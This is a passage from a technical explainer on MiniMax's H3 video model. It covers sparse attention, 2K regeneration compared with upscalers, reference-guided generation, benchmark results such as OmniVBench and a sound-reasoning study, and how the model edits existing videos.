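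Anyone who trains H3 further has to match these settings. *No official trainer?*, by ka1029, lists the two schedules among the conventions that silently break training if they are wrong. Another is that H3's estimates point towards the clean data, while those of many similar models point away from it. Other groups have trained versions that need only four or eight runs, which are useful mainly because they are faster and cheaper.

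### Sparse attention

With 90,720 visual tokens, full attention compares about 8.2 billion pairs in every attention head of every block, 49 times per clip. Most of these comparisons contribute very little. For example, a leaf in the corner of the first frame has hardly any bearing on the woman's mouth ten seconds later.

Sparse attention skips the comparisons that seem least useful. MiniMax trained H3 with it in the last phase of training, but the first release supports only full attention. The company promised the sparse version for a later update, but it doesn't seem to have arrived. In late November 2026, vLLM's guide still used full attention by default, and its sparse options came from other developers.

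One substitute, SubBlock, comes from NVIDIA and needs no retraining. LMSYS describes how it works:

1. It divides the sequence into blocks of 64 tokens.
2. For each block, it makes a cheap estimate of how much every other block matters.
3. It keeps the highest-scoring quarter and runs normal attention on those alone.

The first ten runs still use full attention because they settle the clip's layout. In LMSYS's test, switching away from full attention after those runs cut the time for a ten-second clip from 112 to 77 seconds. The resulting videos had an average similarity of 0.83 to those made with full attention, where 1 means identical. A lower score means the video changed more, but not necessarily that it got worse.

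FastVideo offers a version of H3 with its own sparse attention at 90% sparsity, and *Spark-H3* (2026) describes another block-based method. Neither uses the attention pattern that MiniMax trained with, so they don't show how well H3 would perform with the official code.

### Decoding the result

After the last run, the program discards the rows that held the user's material and splits the rest into picture and sound, which go to separate decoders. The picture decoder is a Transformer that MiniMax trained after finishing the encoder, to reduce the compute needed for decoding and improve the reconstructed picture. The program then combines the frames and the stereo track in an MP4 file.

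*Decoding Without a Decoder* (2026) tries to eliminate the decoder by having the Transformer output pixels directly. This proved difficult with H3 because each token has to produce up to 12,288 colour values, more than twice the 5,376 numbers the Transformer has available for it. A simple output layer has too little capacity for that, so the method needs a small extra network to refine the picture. The results for H3 are preliminary.

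Decoding takes a second on eight B300 chips but can be a bottleneck on smaller systems. In the forum thread *This is currently the best open‑source video model*, a user complains that H3-VisualVAE always processes small, fixed-size tiles, which leaves a fast graphics card mostly idle.

### Starting from text or from fixed frames

The FL2VA version of H3-Base handles four kinds of request:

| Mode | Pictures supplied | What H3 has to generate |
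|---|---|---|
| Text to video | None | The whole clip |
| First frame | One | What happens next |
| Last frame | One | How the scene arrives there |
| First and last frame | Two | A path from one to the other |

In text mode, the user chooses the video's shape. When the user uploads an image as a fixed frame, the video takes that image's shape, and each side of the image must measure between 256 and 5,760 pixels, according to the user guide from MiniMax (2026).

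H3 encodes a fixed frame twice. The text encoder extracts what the picture contains and relates that content to the script, and the visual autoencoder preserves how the picture looks. Both results go into the sequence next to the noisy latents.

H3 works on the whole clip at once, and attention runs both forwards and backwards in time. If a fixed last frame shows the door standing open, every part of the video can use that information from the first run. A fixed last frame is hard for a model that generates video in order, because the earlier frames have to lead to a picture that the model won't reach for many steps.

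A photo has no sound, so in these modes the soundtrack has to come from the script and the picture. For the ramen photo on the model card, H3-Context-IR wrote in the sounds of broth bubbling, chopsticks clinking against plates and a cup landing softly on the table.

### Several shots in one clip

H3 can cut between shots within a clip, which it learned from multi-shot videos in its training data. The usual alternative is to generate each shot separately and join them in an editing program, but then a face or a room can differ from one shot to the next, and the background noise changes abruptly at every cut.

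In H3, all the shots share one sequence. When the model card's starship clip cuts to the captain's face at 4.5 seconds, H3 can refer directly to the earlier shot for her hair and uniform. The sound also continues across the cut.

H3-Base receives the cut times only as text in the script, such as "At 00:04.500". No separate timeline forces a cut on a particular frame, so the model has to place each cut by following the text. This may be harder because each visual token covers four frames. The cut at 4.5 seconds falls exactly between two tokens, but the cut at 2.8 seconds in the shorter version of the clip falls inside one, so the decoder has to separate the two shots. MiniMax hasn't published any test of how accurately H3 follows cut times or how often a character changes between shots. The length limit applies to the whole clip, so three shots can average at most five seconds each.

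### Speech and lip movements

Joint generation should help with dialogue, because the model generates the voice and the mouth movements together. There is little evidence of how well this works. MiniMax has not published a lip-sync score or a word error rate for H3. The word error rate would show how many of the scripted words a listener or a transcription program can recognise.

In an example from MiniMax's model card, a man in a pink suit speaks two short lines. The script specifies that his lips meet "exactly as his voice stops" and that his jaw then stops moving. H3-Context-IR may add such directions because the mouth would otherwise keep moving after the line ends, though one script can't establish that.

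*Kandinsky 6.0 Video* (2026) reports that when people compared H3 with the Kandinsky model, most of their votes on speech quality and synchronisation were ties. The ties don't show whether both models did well or both did badly.

LSE-C, the standard automatic score, would not settle the matter either. It measures how well mouth movements match the sound over a whole clip. *PVSync* (2026) points out that a mouth can move in time with speech and still form the wrong shapes. The lips may not close for a "p", or the teeth may not touch the lip for an "f". Such errors are brief, and an average over the clip can hide them. The researchers collected 1,620 ratings from 180 people of videos from 13 talking-head models, then checked how well each automatic score reproduced the human ranking. LSE-C had a correlation of only 0.34, compared with 0.83 for their own measure, which also examines individual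 speech sounds. A useful test of H3 would also need to examine individual speech sounds, and it would have to cover ordinary scenes with several speakers as well as single faces looking at the camera.

There is even less evidence for languages other than English and Chinese. In its user guide, MiniMax promises reliable speech in 11 languages and says users can explore more than 40 others. The guide lists Arabic among the others, but the model card includes it in the 11 with stable support. MiniMax hasn't published error rates for any of these languages.

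## How H3 produces 2K video

H3-Base's 768p clips look soft on a large screen. To produce a 2K version, H3 generates the clip again, using the 768p version as a guide. Developers usually use super-resolution instead, where a separate network enlarges the finished frames.

### Why super-resolution has to guess

To train a super-resolution network, developers shrink sharp footage, give the network the small version, and adjust its weights until its output resembles the original. The network learns what hair, brick or leaves usually look like up close. But a widescreen 2K frame has about 3.6 times as many pixels as a 768p frame, and many different sharp pictures shrink to the same small one, so the network has to fill in the missing detail with something plausible.

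A plausible guess is good enough for leaves, but often not for text. Suppose an advertiser uploads a photo of a coffee bottle and asks for a video of it on a café counter. In the photo, the digits of the roast date on the label are 40 pixels tall. In the 768p video, the bottle fills less of the frame and the digits are only six pixels tall. H3's compressed video uses a single set of 24 numbers to represent several of these digits, so a 3 and an 8 may both come out as a grey smudge.

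A super-resolution network receives only the smudged date, so it may turn a 3 into a crisp 8 or a shape that isn't a digit. With filmed footage, it can sometimes recover detail by comparing neighbouring frames, because the camera caught a real label from slightly different positions. That is less likely to help with this generated video, which never contained a sharp date. The correct date exists only in the advertiser's photo.

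### Generating the clip again

H3-Regenerate-2K receives the 768p clip along with the script and every file from the original request. MiniMax calls the process "in-context", meaning the 768p clip goes into the model as another reference. When H3 regenerates the label, it can use the 768p clip for the position and lighting of the digits and the photo for their shapes. The script may also quote the date. MiniMax argues that H3 can therefore recover small text and fine details that conventional methods can only estimate.

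The task resembles the reference and editing examples in H3's training, with a more detailed version of the same clip as the target.

How much this helps depends on what the user supplied. With a text-only request, the script can give the wording of a label but not its exact typeface. If the weave of the barista's shirt isn't in any file or in the script, H3 has to invent it, just as a super-resolution network would. The smallest print H3 can recover from a reference photo also depends on how far it shrinks the photo before encoding it, which MiniMax hasn't disclosed.

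For the hosted service, MiniMax's *Create Video Regeneration Task* tells developers to submit exactly the inputs that produced the 768p clip and warns that any mismatch may spoil the result. The text has to be the final script, not the user's original request. The page's examples are confusing because they contain one-sentence requests, including the one about the starship captain. A developer who used H3-Context-IR and followed those examples would send the wrong text.

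The clip must also have a soundtrack, run at 24 frames per second and match H3's own 768p frame sizes and lengths. MiniMax says the service is not a general-purpose upscaler. ComfyUI is a program for building image and video workflows from connected blocks. The documentation for its regeneration block adds that the clip must be unmodified, so an editor should regenerate a clip before cutting it or adjusting its colours. ComfyUI also rules out using a 2K result as the source, so users can't repeat the process to reach 4K.

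### Dimensions and token counts

MiniMax also calls the larger size 1440p in its user guide, because the shorter side is 1440 pixels for every aspect ratio from 16:9 to 9:16. Wider formats have a shorter side of less than 1440 pixels and about 3.7 million pixels in total. The square sizes below follow from the general rule.

| Shape | 768p size | 2K size | Tokens per time step, 768p | Tokens per time step, 2K |
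|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16:9 | 1344 × 768 | 2560 × 1440 | 1,008 | 3,600 |
| 21:9 | 1536 × 672 | 2976 × 1248 | 1,008 | 3,627 |
| 1:1 | 768 × 768 | 1440 × 1440 | 576 | 2,025 |

The widescreen 2K frame is slightly wider in proportion than the 768p one, so it isn't an exact enlargement.

At one token per 32 by 32 pixels and a nominal 90 time steps, a widescreen 15-second clip needs 80 × 45 × 90 = 324,000 visual tokens at 2K, about 3.6 times the 90,720 it needs at 768p. With full attention, the number of comparisons between tokens rises nearly thirteenfold, from 8.2 billion to 105 billion. The sequence also includes the 768p clip. If that clip keeps all its tokens, the total is 414,720, and the number of comparisons is about 21 times that for the 768p clip alone.

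The actual token counts are probably higher. *Sol-H3* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) confirms that H3 encodes video in separate 17-frame chunks. If each chunk needs an extra time step, the 2K clip has about 385,000 tokens, but the ratio between the 2K and 768p token counts stays the same.

MiniMax hasn't said how many denoising steps the second pass uses. If it used the standard 49 runs of the Transformer and full attention, the second pass would take at least 3.6 times as long as the first on the same chips. But when the reseller Atlas Cloud requested a four-second clip at each size, the 768p version took 130 seconds and the 2K version took 181. MiniMax probably uses fewer steps, sparse attention or more chips for the second pass. This inference is rough because each time comes from one request and may include waiting in a queue.

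### Does regeneration recover small text?

MiniMax supports its claim with examples rather than measurements. The model card links to 768p and 2K versions of three videos but includes no conventionally upscaled versions for comparison. In the launch post, MiniMax acknowledges that H3's visual detail still needs work in some scenarios.

Atlas Cloud's *MiniMax H3 2K vs 768P* (2026) comes closest to testing the claim, though the company sells access to H3 and so isn't neutral. It used an image generator to make a 2048 by 1152 pixel still of a coffee bottle, with the coffee's origin, the volume and the roast date in small print on the label. It then used the still as the fixed first frame for two H3 videos, one at 2K and one at 768p, and also ran the 768p video through its own upscaler.

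| Version | Small print | Rest of the label |
|---|---|---|
| H3 at 768p | Unreadable | Four thick brown drips that weren't in the still |
| The same 768p clip, upscaled | Unreadable | Sharper title and paper grain, with the same four drips |
| H3 at 2K | Readable | One thin drip |

The video prompt didn't include the words on the label, so H3 must have got them from the still, either directly or through a script that described it. This is what MiniMax's argument predicts.

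But the 2K video came from a separate request, not from the 768p clip in the test. H3 would first have made a new 768p version for that request, which Atlas Cloud never saw, and the label may already have been cleaner in it. Legibility seems to vary between attempts, since the same small print was readable at 768p in another of the company's tests, which had no fixed first frame. The comparison also covers only one bottle and one upscaler.

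In the test without a fixed frame, Atlas Cloud submitted the same prompt at 768p and at 2K and got two different videos. The counter changed from warm wood to pale stone, and a shelf appeared behind the barista. This is a problem for anyone who makes cheap 768p drafts, picks a favourite and resubmits its prompt at 2K, because they will get a new take. Fixing the first frame kept the set and framing much the same. MiniMax's regeneration service should do better because it starts from the chosen draft, but Atlas Cloud didn't offer it.

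Nobody seems to have published a test of how well people can read the text in a 768p clip after it has been run through H3-Regenerate-2K and, separately, through several upscalers. Testers should also check what else regeneration changes, because a model that generates the clip again could alter an actor's expression or gesture, whereas an upscaler keeps the performance as it is.

### Is the 2K module available to download?

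By late November 2026, there was no sign that MiniMax had released H3-Regenerate-2K. When AlperKTS asked for a release date in *Minimax H3 2K Upscaler*, the reply was that MiniMax would release it once the technology "becomes stable". The answer in another forum thread, *H3-Regenerate-2K open weights*, was "Still working on it". vLLM's November guide to running MiniMax H3 lists no 2K module among the downloadable components. MiniMax did release the weights of H3-Image that month, but that model generates and edits still images, according to TechNode's *MiniMax releases H3-Image weights* (2026).

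It isn't clear how much is missing from the download. MiniMax says the module uses the H3 base model, but hasn't said whether it also needs extra training or weights. One user in AlperKTS's thread suggested that people might only need to feed the 768p clip back into the base model.

For now, people who run H3-Base themselves can use the hosted service for the last step by uploading the 768p clip to MiniMax's servers, along with the script and files that produced it. Approved customers can instead give the ID of an earlier task, but only if their own account created it on MiniMax's service within the past seven days.

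### Reaching 2K without MiniMax

Users who want to keep everything on their own machine need another method. Sogni Labs' *The Best Open-Weight 2K Upscaler for MiniMax H3 Video* (2026) compares five upscalers, using 6.6-second clips enlarged from 768p to 2520 by 1440 pixels. Its reported times include loading the model and exporting the video.

| Method | RTX 4090 | RTX 5090 | Sogni Labs' assessment |
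|---|---|---|---|
| Lanczos, a conventional resize | 29 s | – | No AI-generated detail |
| NVIDIA RTX VSR | 40 s | – | Fastest AI method |
| FlashVSR v1.1 | 186 s | 116 s | Sharpest detail, but fine textures shimmer when the camera moves |
| SeedVR2 7B | 648 s | – | Softer and more natural, but too slow |
| Community latent upscaler with H3 refinement | – | 474 s | Slightly softer than FlashVSR, but steady when the camera moves |

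Sogni Labs recommends FlashVSR for mostly static shots and the community upscaler for most other H3 videos. It offers both on its platform. The company ran each method once and judged the results by eye. The community upscaler worked on a different take of the scene from the one used on the RTX 4090. The comparison didn't include MiniMax's own regeneration.

The community method is the closest of the five to what MiniMax does, because H3 itself adds the detail. ComfyUI Wiki's *MiniMax H3 2x Latent Upscaler* (2026) explains the method's two stages, using a version by the developer Mamad8. A small network first doubles the height and width of the clip's latents. Mamad8 trained it to match the latents of clips resized with a Lanczos filter, so it mostly learned to enlarge video in the ordinary way without decoding it. Its output can look softer than the original.

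The second stage adds the new detail. The program adds some noise back to the enlarged latents, and H3 removes it at the larger size. Because the noise is only partial, the shot keeps its layout. One user ran 25 steps at a small size and then 8 at the larger one.

In the community method, H3 starts from a noisy copy of the enlarged draft. MiniMax's module uses the draft as reference material and presumably starts from pure noise, so it may be better able to correct mistakes. Both methods can use the original script and references. For the community method, the user has to save these along with the clip's latents, since a finished MP4 isn't enough.

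Doubling the width and height of a widescreen 768p clip gives 2688 by 1536 pixels, slightly larger than MiniMax's 2K. Sogni Labs made a 15-second clip at that size on one RTX 5090, using a fast four-step version of H3 for the first pass. The whole process took 14 minutes and 21 seconds and used nearly all of the card's 32 GB of memory.

Other developers have made the method easier to run. Tr1dae's add-on puts both passes into one workflow. According to ComfyUI Wiki's *MiniMax H3 Trained 2x Latent Upscaler Ships With ComfyUI Nodes* (2026), users went from half a megapixel to 1080p in under five minutes. For graphics cards with less memory, ComfyUI Wiki's *MMH3 Ultimate Upscale* (2026) describes a tool that splits the clip into short segments and each frame into tiles. It processes one tile at a time, so its memory use depends on the size of a tile instead of the whole video.

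## Guiding a new video with images, clips and sound

Users can give the Ref2VA version of H3-Base a photo, clip or recording as a reference for a particular face, dance or voice that words can describe only roughly. H3 then has to determine which part of each file to use and where to apply it.

### Input limits

MiniMax allows up to 12 reference files in one request, within these limits:

| | Images | Video clips | Recordings |
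|---|---|---|---|
| Number of files | Up to 9 | Up to 3 | Up to 3 |
| Length of each | – | 2–15 s | 2–15 s |
| Combined length | – | Up to 15 s | Up to 15 s |
| Size of each | Up to 30 MB | Up to 50 MB | Up to 15 MB |
| Format | JPG, PNG, WebP, HEIC or HEIF | H.264 or H.265 | WAV or MP3 |

The last two rows come from MiniMax's user guide. The three maximums add up to 15 files, which is over the total limit, so a user can't reach all three at once. A recording also needs at least one image or clip with it, so someone who has only a song has to add something like the album cover.

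For the shape of the new video, the user chooses one of six aspect ratios or lets H3 pick.

MiniMax hasn't explained the limits, but a likely reason is the amount of computation, because the references join the same sequence as the new video. If H3 encodes a 15-second clip at the size of the output, a request for a 15-second video has about twice as many visual tokens as it would without the clip, and full attention makes about four times as many comparisons between tokens.

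### What a reference can control

fal's *MiniMax H3 Prompting Guide + 44 Video Examples* (2026) pairs finished videos with the prompts and files behind them. fal is a cloud company that sells access to H3, and it presumably picked videos that worked. The prompts are still a good guide to what each kind of file can contribute.

| Quality | Usual reference | Example from fal |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Image | A man in a romance game keeps his face, hairstyle and costume |
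| Product | Image | A woman takes a particular bag out of the boot of a car |
| Style | Image | A fashion film takes its texture and mood from a picture |
| Camera movement | Clip | A new shot repeats a Hitchcock-style camera move |
| Motion | Clip | Two characters from pictures perform a street dance |
| Voice | Recording | A character speaks new lines in the recorded voice |

The same type of file can serve different purposes. In one of fal's prompts, a clip supplies the cutting rhythm, the transitions and the music for a video made from six pictures. In another, one image is a storyboard that sets the order and pace of the shots, while a second image defines the character who appears in them.

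### Assigning roles in plain language

The user states each reference's exact role in the prompt.

fal's bag example uses four pictures. The prompt assigns the first to the mood, location and film texture, the second to the actress, the third to the bag and the fourth to the brand mark at the end. It then tells the story in words: a woman walks to the back of a vintage car on a desert highway, takes out the bag, shares a quiet moment with a man nearby and leaves. If the user uploaded the same four pictures with only the story, H3 would have to guess whether the setting should come from the first picture or from whatever is behind the actress in the second.

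fal also recommends listing the features that have to survive. For a character in a historical fantasy, its prompt names the silver crown, the indigo ribbon, the pale robe and the long tassels, among other things. This gives H3 a description to check against the picture, though fal doesn't compare results with and without such a list.

References can also overlap, such as when a woman comes from a clip and her outfit from a separate picture. A reply in *Some question about VIDEO_PROMPT_WRITING_GUIDE_ref_en.md* recommends defining the outfit as its own subject and stating that the woman wears it. If the outfit doesn't need separate tracking, the user can describe it as part of the woman.

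H3 may still make a mistake when a reference's role looks clear to the user. In the failed character swap from *Update documentation to Please add how to character swap*, the script told H3 to take the viewpoint, the subject's placement and the shot order from the two storyboard pictures, but never told it to leave out the people in those pictures. fal finds that H3 responds well to instructions about what not to show, so it would have been worth trying to exclude them explicitly.

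### A singer, a camera move and a recording

In MiniMax's singer example, one sentence tells the model to take the Hitchcock camera movement from Video 1 and the character from Image 2, with vocals "matching Audio 3". The movement is presumably the dolly zoom from *Vertigo*, in which the camera moves forward or back while the lens zooms the opposite way, so the subject stays the same size and the background seems to stretch.

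*ORAV* (2026), a benchmark for requests that mix pictures, clips and recordings, provides a useful way to break this down. For each reference, it considers what the model should take, which part of the new video should receive it, and what should stay behind. The singer request then looks like this:

| File | What H3 should take | Where it belongs | What should stay behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video 1 | The camera's path and zoom | The whole shot | The clip's people, place and soundtrack |
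| Image 2 | The character's face, hair and clothes | The singer | The frozen pose |
| Audio 3 | The vocals | The singer's voice and mouth | Depends on what "matching" means |

The user's sentence covers the first three columns but nothing in the fourth. A person would fill in most of the exclusions without thinking, but H3-Context-IR has to infer them.

"Matching" a recording can mean using the recording itself on the soundtrack, with the character miming to it, or generating a new performance in the same voice. H3's scripts label these cases separately, and the model card's example with the man in the pink suit includes both. The script marks the original clip's background music for partial copying, so the music continues under the dialogue. It marks the separate voice recording as a reference, so H3 imitates the voice while the man speaks new lines.

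fal's examples include what seems to be the request behind that script. It contains the man's two lines and an instruction for H3 to match the voice in "Audio 1". In the script, the same recording is Audio 2 because the clip's own soundtrack is Audio 1. People who write their own scripts may match the voice to the wrong audio if they don't account for this change in numbering.

fal has a variant of the singer prompt that uses three clips. The camera movement comes from the first, the singer from the second, and both the vocals and the physical delivery from the third. A clip of a performance shows how a singer breathes, moves and opens her mouth, which H3 would otherwise have to invent from the sound.

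MiniMax shows only one result for its prompt, so it's unclear how often the combination works. *ORAV* compares five leading systems on 380 tasks, each with 2 to 10 references, and finds that they repeatedly copy a reference instead of using it as the prompt directs. For example, the new video may include the dancer and room from a clip that should supply only a dance, or repeat the words from a recording that should supply only a voice. In the singer example, the same mistake would put the actors from Video 1 in the new shot.

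### OmniVBench: 813 tests with visual references

Li, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *OmniVBench*, tested H3 and ten other models on 813 requests with reference images, clips or both. The researchers work at Tencent and two universities. They divided the requests into seven families:

| Family | Cases | What the references supply |
|---|---|---|
| Content | 112 | An object, a character or a scene |
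| Motion | 95 | An action or a camera movement |
| Style | 43 | A visual style, such as watercolour or film noir |
| Structure | 108 | Moving line drawings, rough storyboards or plain grey 3D shapes |
| Narrative | 120 | A story to retell, a storyboard grid or a shot to follow on from |
| Multi-content | 112 | Several pictures of different characters, objects or scenes |
| Cross-aspect | 223 | Content combined with motion, style, structure or narrative |

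The prompts give the purpose of each reference but don't describe what it shows. In a camera test, for example, the model has to copy the movement in the clip, but the prompt doesn't call it an orbit or a pan, so the model has to infer it from the clip. In some content tests, the model has to use only the material or pattern of an object. In others, the reference shows a group of people, and the prompt identifies the right one by position or appearance.

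#### How the scoring works

Each video receives three scores, which count equally:

- Reference fidelity measures how accurately the video reproduces what it should take from the references.
- Instruction realization measures whether the model took the right features, gave them to the right targets and carried out the rest of the prompt.
- Video quality combines automatic ratings of technical quality, visual appeal and physical plausibility.

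Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores the first two. For each case, it selects the relevant criteria and turns them into specific questions, which people check before the test. Gemini then answers all 12,172 questions, about 15 per case, on a scale of 1 to 5 for fidelity and 1 to 3 for instructions.

To check these scores, three people rated the outputs for 100 of the cases. Their ratings correlated well with the automatic scores, at 0.81 for fidelity, 0.78 for instructions and 0.86 for quality. But Gemini gets still frames rather than the moving video, so it can miss a brief jerk between two frames. For most references it gets 8 to 20 frames, and for motion it gets ten pairs that show the reference and the new video at matching moments.

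#### Results by task

These are the results for H3 and the five strongest closed models:

| Family | H3 | Seedance 2.5 | Seedance 2.0 | HappyHorse 1.0 | Gemini Omni | Kling 3.0 Omni |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 78.86 | 78.88 | 79.00 | 75.90 | 75.02 | 75.99 |
| Motion | 65.32 | 66.10 | 63.05 | 68.58 | 62.25 | 64.20 |
| Style | 66.24 | 67.13 | 63.73 | 65.62 | 69.24 | 55.90 |
| Structure | 72.94 | 73.35 | 68.36 | 69.46 | 70.13 | 71.12 |
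| Narrative | 73.90 | 73.97 | 73.76 | 72.34 | 75.11 | 68.59 |
| Multi-content | 77.22 | 77.77 | 76.63 | 74.62 | 73.36 | 75.98 |
| Cross-aspect | 72.36 | 71.53 | 71.83 | 69.71 | 70.18 | 68.33 |
| Overall | 72.41 | 72.68 | 70.91 | 70.89 | 70.76 | 68.59 |

H3 and Seedance 2.5 are effectively tied, with overall scores 0.27 points apart. The overall score weights all seven families of test cases equally, although the style family has 43 cases and the cross-aspect family has 223. If every case counted equally, the gap would shrink to about 0.05 points. The next-best open model, Bernini, scored 56.95.

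H3 came first in the cross-aspect family, which is closest to the singer example because each request combines different kinds of reference. This fits MiniMax's argument for training one model on many tasks together. But H3 led Seedance 2.0 by only half a point, and Seedance's developers may have trained it in a similar way.

Li and colleagues also report how often each model took the right features from a reference and applied them to the right target. H3 scored between 92 and 98 out of 100 in every family. Gemini Omni was the only other model to stay above 90 in all of them; Seedance 2.5 dropped to 88 on structure. H3 therefore seems to interpret most role assignments correctly when the prompt states them.

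H3 is less precise at reproducing what it takes from reference material, especially movement. In the motion family, it scored about 94 to 95 on both parts of instruction realization, but its combined score was only 65.32. The other two scores must therefore average about 51, compared with about 69 in the content family. Unless H3's picture quality falls sharply in motion tests, it loses most of those points by copying the action or camera move inaccurately. The other models show a similar weakness, as none reached 70 on motion.

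The researchers ran H3 with scripts from H3-Context-IR. The benchmark excludes reference recordings, so it can't show how well H3 copies a voice.

### Copying voices and performances

*HumanCtrl-Bench* (2026) does cover voices. It ranks H3 against Seedance 2.0, Seedance 2.5, Kling 4.0 and Wan 3.0 on videos of people. In the table, 1 is the best rank and 5 is the worst, and a half rank means a tie.

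| Reference task | H3's rank, one subject | H3's rank, several subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Appearance and voice | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Appearance | 3.5 | 4 |
| Joint reference | 4.5 | 5 |
| Performance transfer | 5 | 5 |

H3 ties with Wan 3.0 for first place on both tasks that explicitly involve a voice, but comes last at transferring a performance. These results and the motion scores in OmniVBench suggest that H3 is a better choice for copying a person's voice than their movement. Wan 3.0 is first or tied for first on every task in the table.

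Ranks don't show the size of the differences, so H3 could be last by a small margin. Each of the two joint-reference ranks also comes from fewer than 20 cases.

One user got much worse results using a face and a voice together. In *MiniMax H3 Ref2VA + audio recasts identity*, the user made five-second clips from one photo and used face-recognition software to score how closely the person in each clip resembled the photo, with 1 being a perfect match.

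| How the user supplied the photo | Speech recording | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| As a fixed frame | No | 0.89 |
| As a reference, 8 steps | Yes | 0.09 |
| As a reference, native Ref2VA version, 18 steps | Yes | 0.07 |

The low scores mean H3 effectively generated a different person. But the user never tried the photo as a reference without the recording, so the test doesn't show that the sound caused the problem. The fixed frame also had an advantage because it put the correct face in the video from the start. The user suspected a wrong connection in the ComfyUI workflow, and H3's strong ranking for appearance and voice makes a setup problem more likely.

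### When the prompt withholds the answer

The prompts in OmniVBench specify what H3 should copy. For their reasoning study, Zhao and colleagues instead built 517 cases in which H3 had to find the answer in the pictures, clips or recordings.

In one example, one of three cups made of different materials falls off a table, and the sound reveals which. In another, a ball rolls into the road in front of a car. A child might run after it, so a sensible continuation has the car stop before any child appears.

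The researchers used ChatGPT and the language model Qwen3 to draft prompts. Experts then revised any that gave away the answer or required assumptions the files didn't support. Each case went through ten rounds of review. Some source material came from public collections of sounds, videos and robot footage, and some from other AI models, including Seedance 2.0.

Three experts independently judged each of H3's videos, then cross-checked their decisions. Many different videos could pass, but even a realistic one failed if the wrong thing happened in it.

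| What H3 received | What it had to work out | Cases | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The start of a video | What should happen next | 100 | 56.00% |
| A video and a recording | How the sound should affect the video | 71 | 47.89% |
| Several views of one scene | How the views and objects fit together | 200 | 43.50% |
| A picture and a recording | Which event the sound belongs to | 146 | 27.40% |
| All cases | | 517 | 41.97% |

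The gap of almost 29 points between the first and fourth rows is too large to be due to chance. But the two groups have different scenes and requested results, so the gap doesn't prove that H3 handles video better than sound in general.

Success also varied within each group. When continuing a video, H3 succeeded in all nine traffic cases but only one of six puzzles. When given a picture and a recording, it succeeded in 55% of cases with sounds of nature and 18% of those with machinery. In some of the successful cases, H3 showed a cabinet opening to match the sound of one opening, or paper moving in a typewriter to match the sound of typing.

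The cases with several views are further from ordinary use. In the published examples, H3 received the first and last frames from cameras on a robot's left and right wrists. It had to generate both views side by side, keep them synchronised, and show the robot completing a task, such as putting a measuring cup and a wooden spoon on a tray. These prompts do name the action, but they leave H3 to work out how the two views fit together. A failure here is weak evidence about whether H3 can combine three photos of a handbag.

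#### Why sound may be harder

H3 may struggle with sound partly because recordings bypass its text encoder. For the right cup to fall, either H3-Context-IR has to recognise the sound and name the cup in the script, or the Transformer has to connect the sound with the material by itself. Zhao and colleagues don't mention using H3-Context-IR, which might have improved the results.

#### Four kinds of failure

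The researchers group H3's mistakes into four types:

- H3 connects the evidence with the wrong thing. In a scene with a cat and a dog, it generated a plausible event but confused the two possible sources of the sound.
- The right objects appear, but the event doesn't take place. H3 showed a can, for instance, without properly showing someone open it.
- The video breaks physical rules or shows an impossible change. A Rubik's Cube, for example, didn't move through valid positions.
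- Something that the video has already established changes later. A spoon that is on the tray in one moment and back on the table in the next would be a mistake of this type.

The first type looks like a problem of understanding and the third like a problem of rendering, but a finished video can't confirm either cause. H3 might recognise the sound of a metal cup but fail to animate the fall, or it might pick a cup at random without using the sound. Zhao and colleagues suggest that removing one of the inputs, or changing the sound while keeping the picture the same, could separate these explanations.

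Such experiments would also provide a baseline. In a scene with three cups, a model that ignored the recording would still choose the right cup about a third of the time, so the 27.40% success rate alone doesn't show how much H3 gained from the sound.

H3's success rate of 41.97% means it is unreliable at these tasks. The study tested no other model, so it doesn't show whether Seedance or Kling would do better or worse.

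### Why the two scores differ

H3's 72.41 in OmniVBench is an average of partial marks, not a success rate, and a third of it comes from video quality. A video that copies most of a dance and looks good can score well despite a few wrong steps. The 41.97% in the reasoning study is the share of videos that passed, so a video that shows the wrong cup falling gets no credit, even if it looks beautiful.

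The tasks also differ in how much the prompt specifies. An OmniVBench prompt might specify that the person in a picture should perform the action in a clip, and H3 has to reproduce both accurately. In the cup example, H3 has to infer what the video should show before generating it. H3's weakest results in the reasoning study also involved reference recordings, which OmniVBench doesn't include.

Most users already know what they want to see. If they want a metal cup to fall, they can say so in the prompt, and H3 only has to generate the fall and its sound.

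## Editing and extending existing videos

When H3 edits a video, it generates a whole new clip from noise, so it has to recreate everything the user wanted to keep. If an editor darkens the sky in a shot, ordinary editing software changes only the sky's pixels. To make the same edit, H3 also has to reproduce the actor's face, the brick wall behind her and the passing cars.

The Ref2VA version of H3-Base takes the source clip as a reference video, just as it takes a clip that supplies a dance or a camera movement. Only the script identifies the source clip as the video to reproduce. The Transformer can draw on the source at every step, but nothing forces the new pixels to match the old ones.

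Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *Causal Dioramas* how much the source clip contributes to H3's edits. They edited real videos in two ways. In one, H3 received the source clip and the instruction. In the other, it received only a written description of the source, altered to fit the instruction, and starting noise recovered from the original video. On a 100-point scale for preserving whatever the instruction didn't mention, the first method scored 91.4 and the second 55.5.

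H3 also returns edited clips in its own format, so footage shot in 4K at 60 frames per second comes back at 24 frames per second and at most 2K. The length may change too, because H3's clips have 17*n* + 5 frames, where *n* is a whole number. A five-second source with 120 frames has to become 107 or 124. An editor with a one-minute shot has to cut it into at least four pieces, because the source can last no more than 15 seconds. H3 edits each piece separately, so an added fog bank may look different from one piece to the next.

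### New lines for the man in the pink suit

MiniMax's model card shows the inputs and result of an edit. The source clip has background music and shows a young man in a bright pink suit on a grassy hill, holding a small black lamb, with white lambs behind him. The user also supplied a voice recording and two lines of dialogue, "Follow the wind, live free" and "Leave worries behind, enjoy the moment." In the new five-second clip, the man speaks those lines in that voice.

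H3-Context-IR wrote the script. It first gives each piece of material a label and classifies the job as "video editing + audio reference + audio reuse". The retention section then assigns a treatment to each piece:

| Material | Label in the script | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| The man | `fully_preserved` | The same face, hair, suit and lamb, with new mouth movements |
| The source clip | `fully_preserved` | The same framing, evening light, hill and white lambs |
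| The clip's soundtrack | `partially_copy` | The music continues quietly under the speech |
| The voice recording | `reference` | H3 imitates the voice but not the recorded words |

These labels are instructions, which H3 can follow well or badly. Even for the partly copied music, H3 generates a new stereo mix with similar music under the voice, whereas a sound editor would lay the voice over the original recording.

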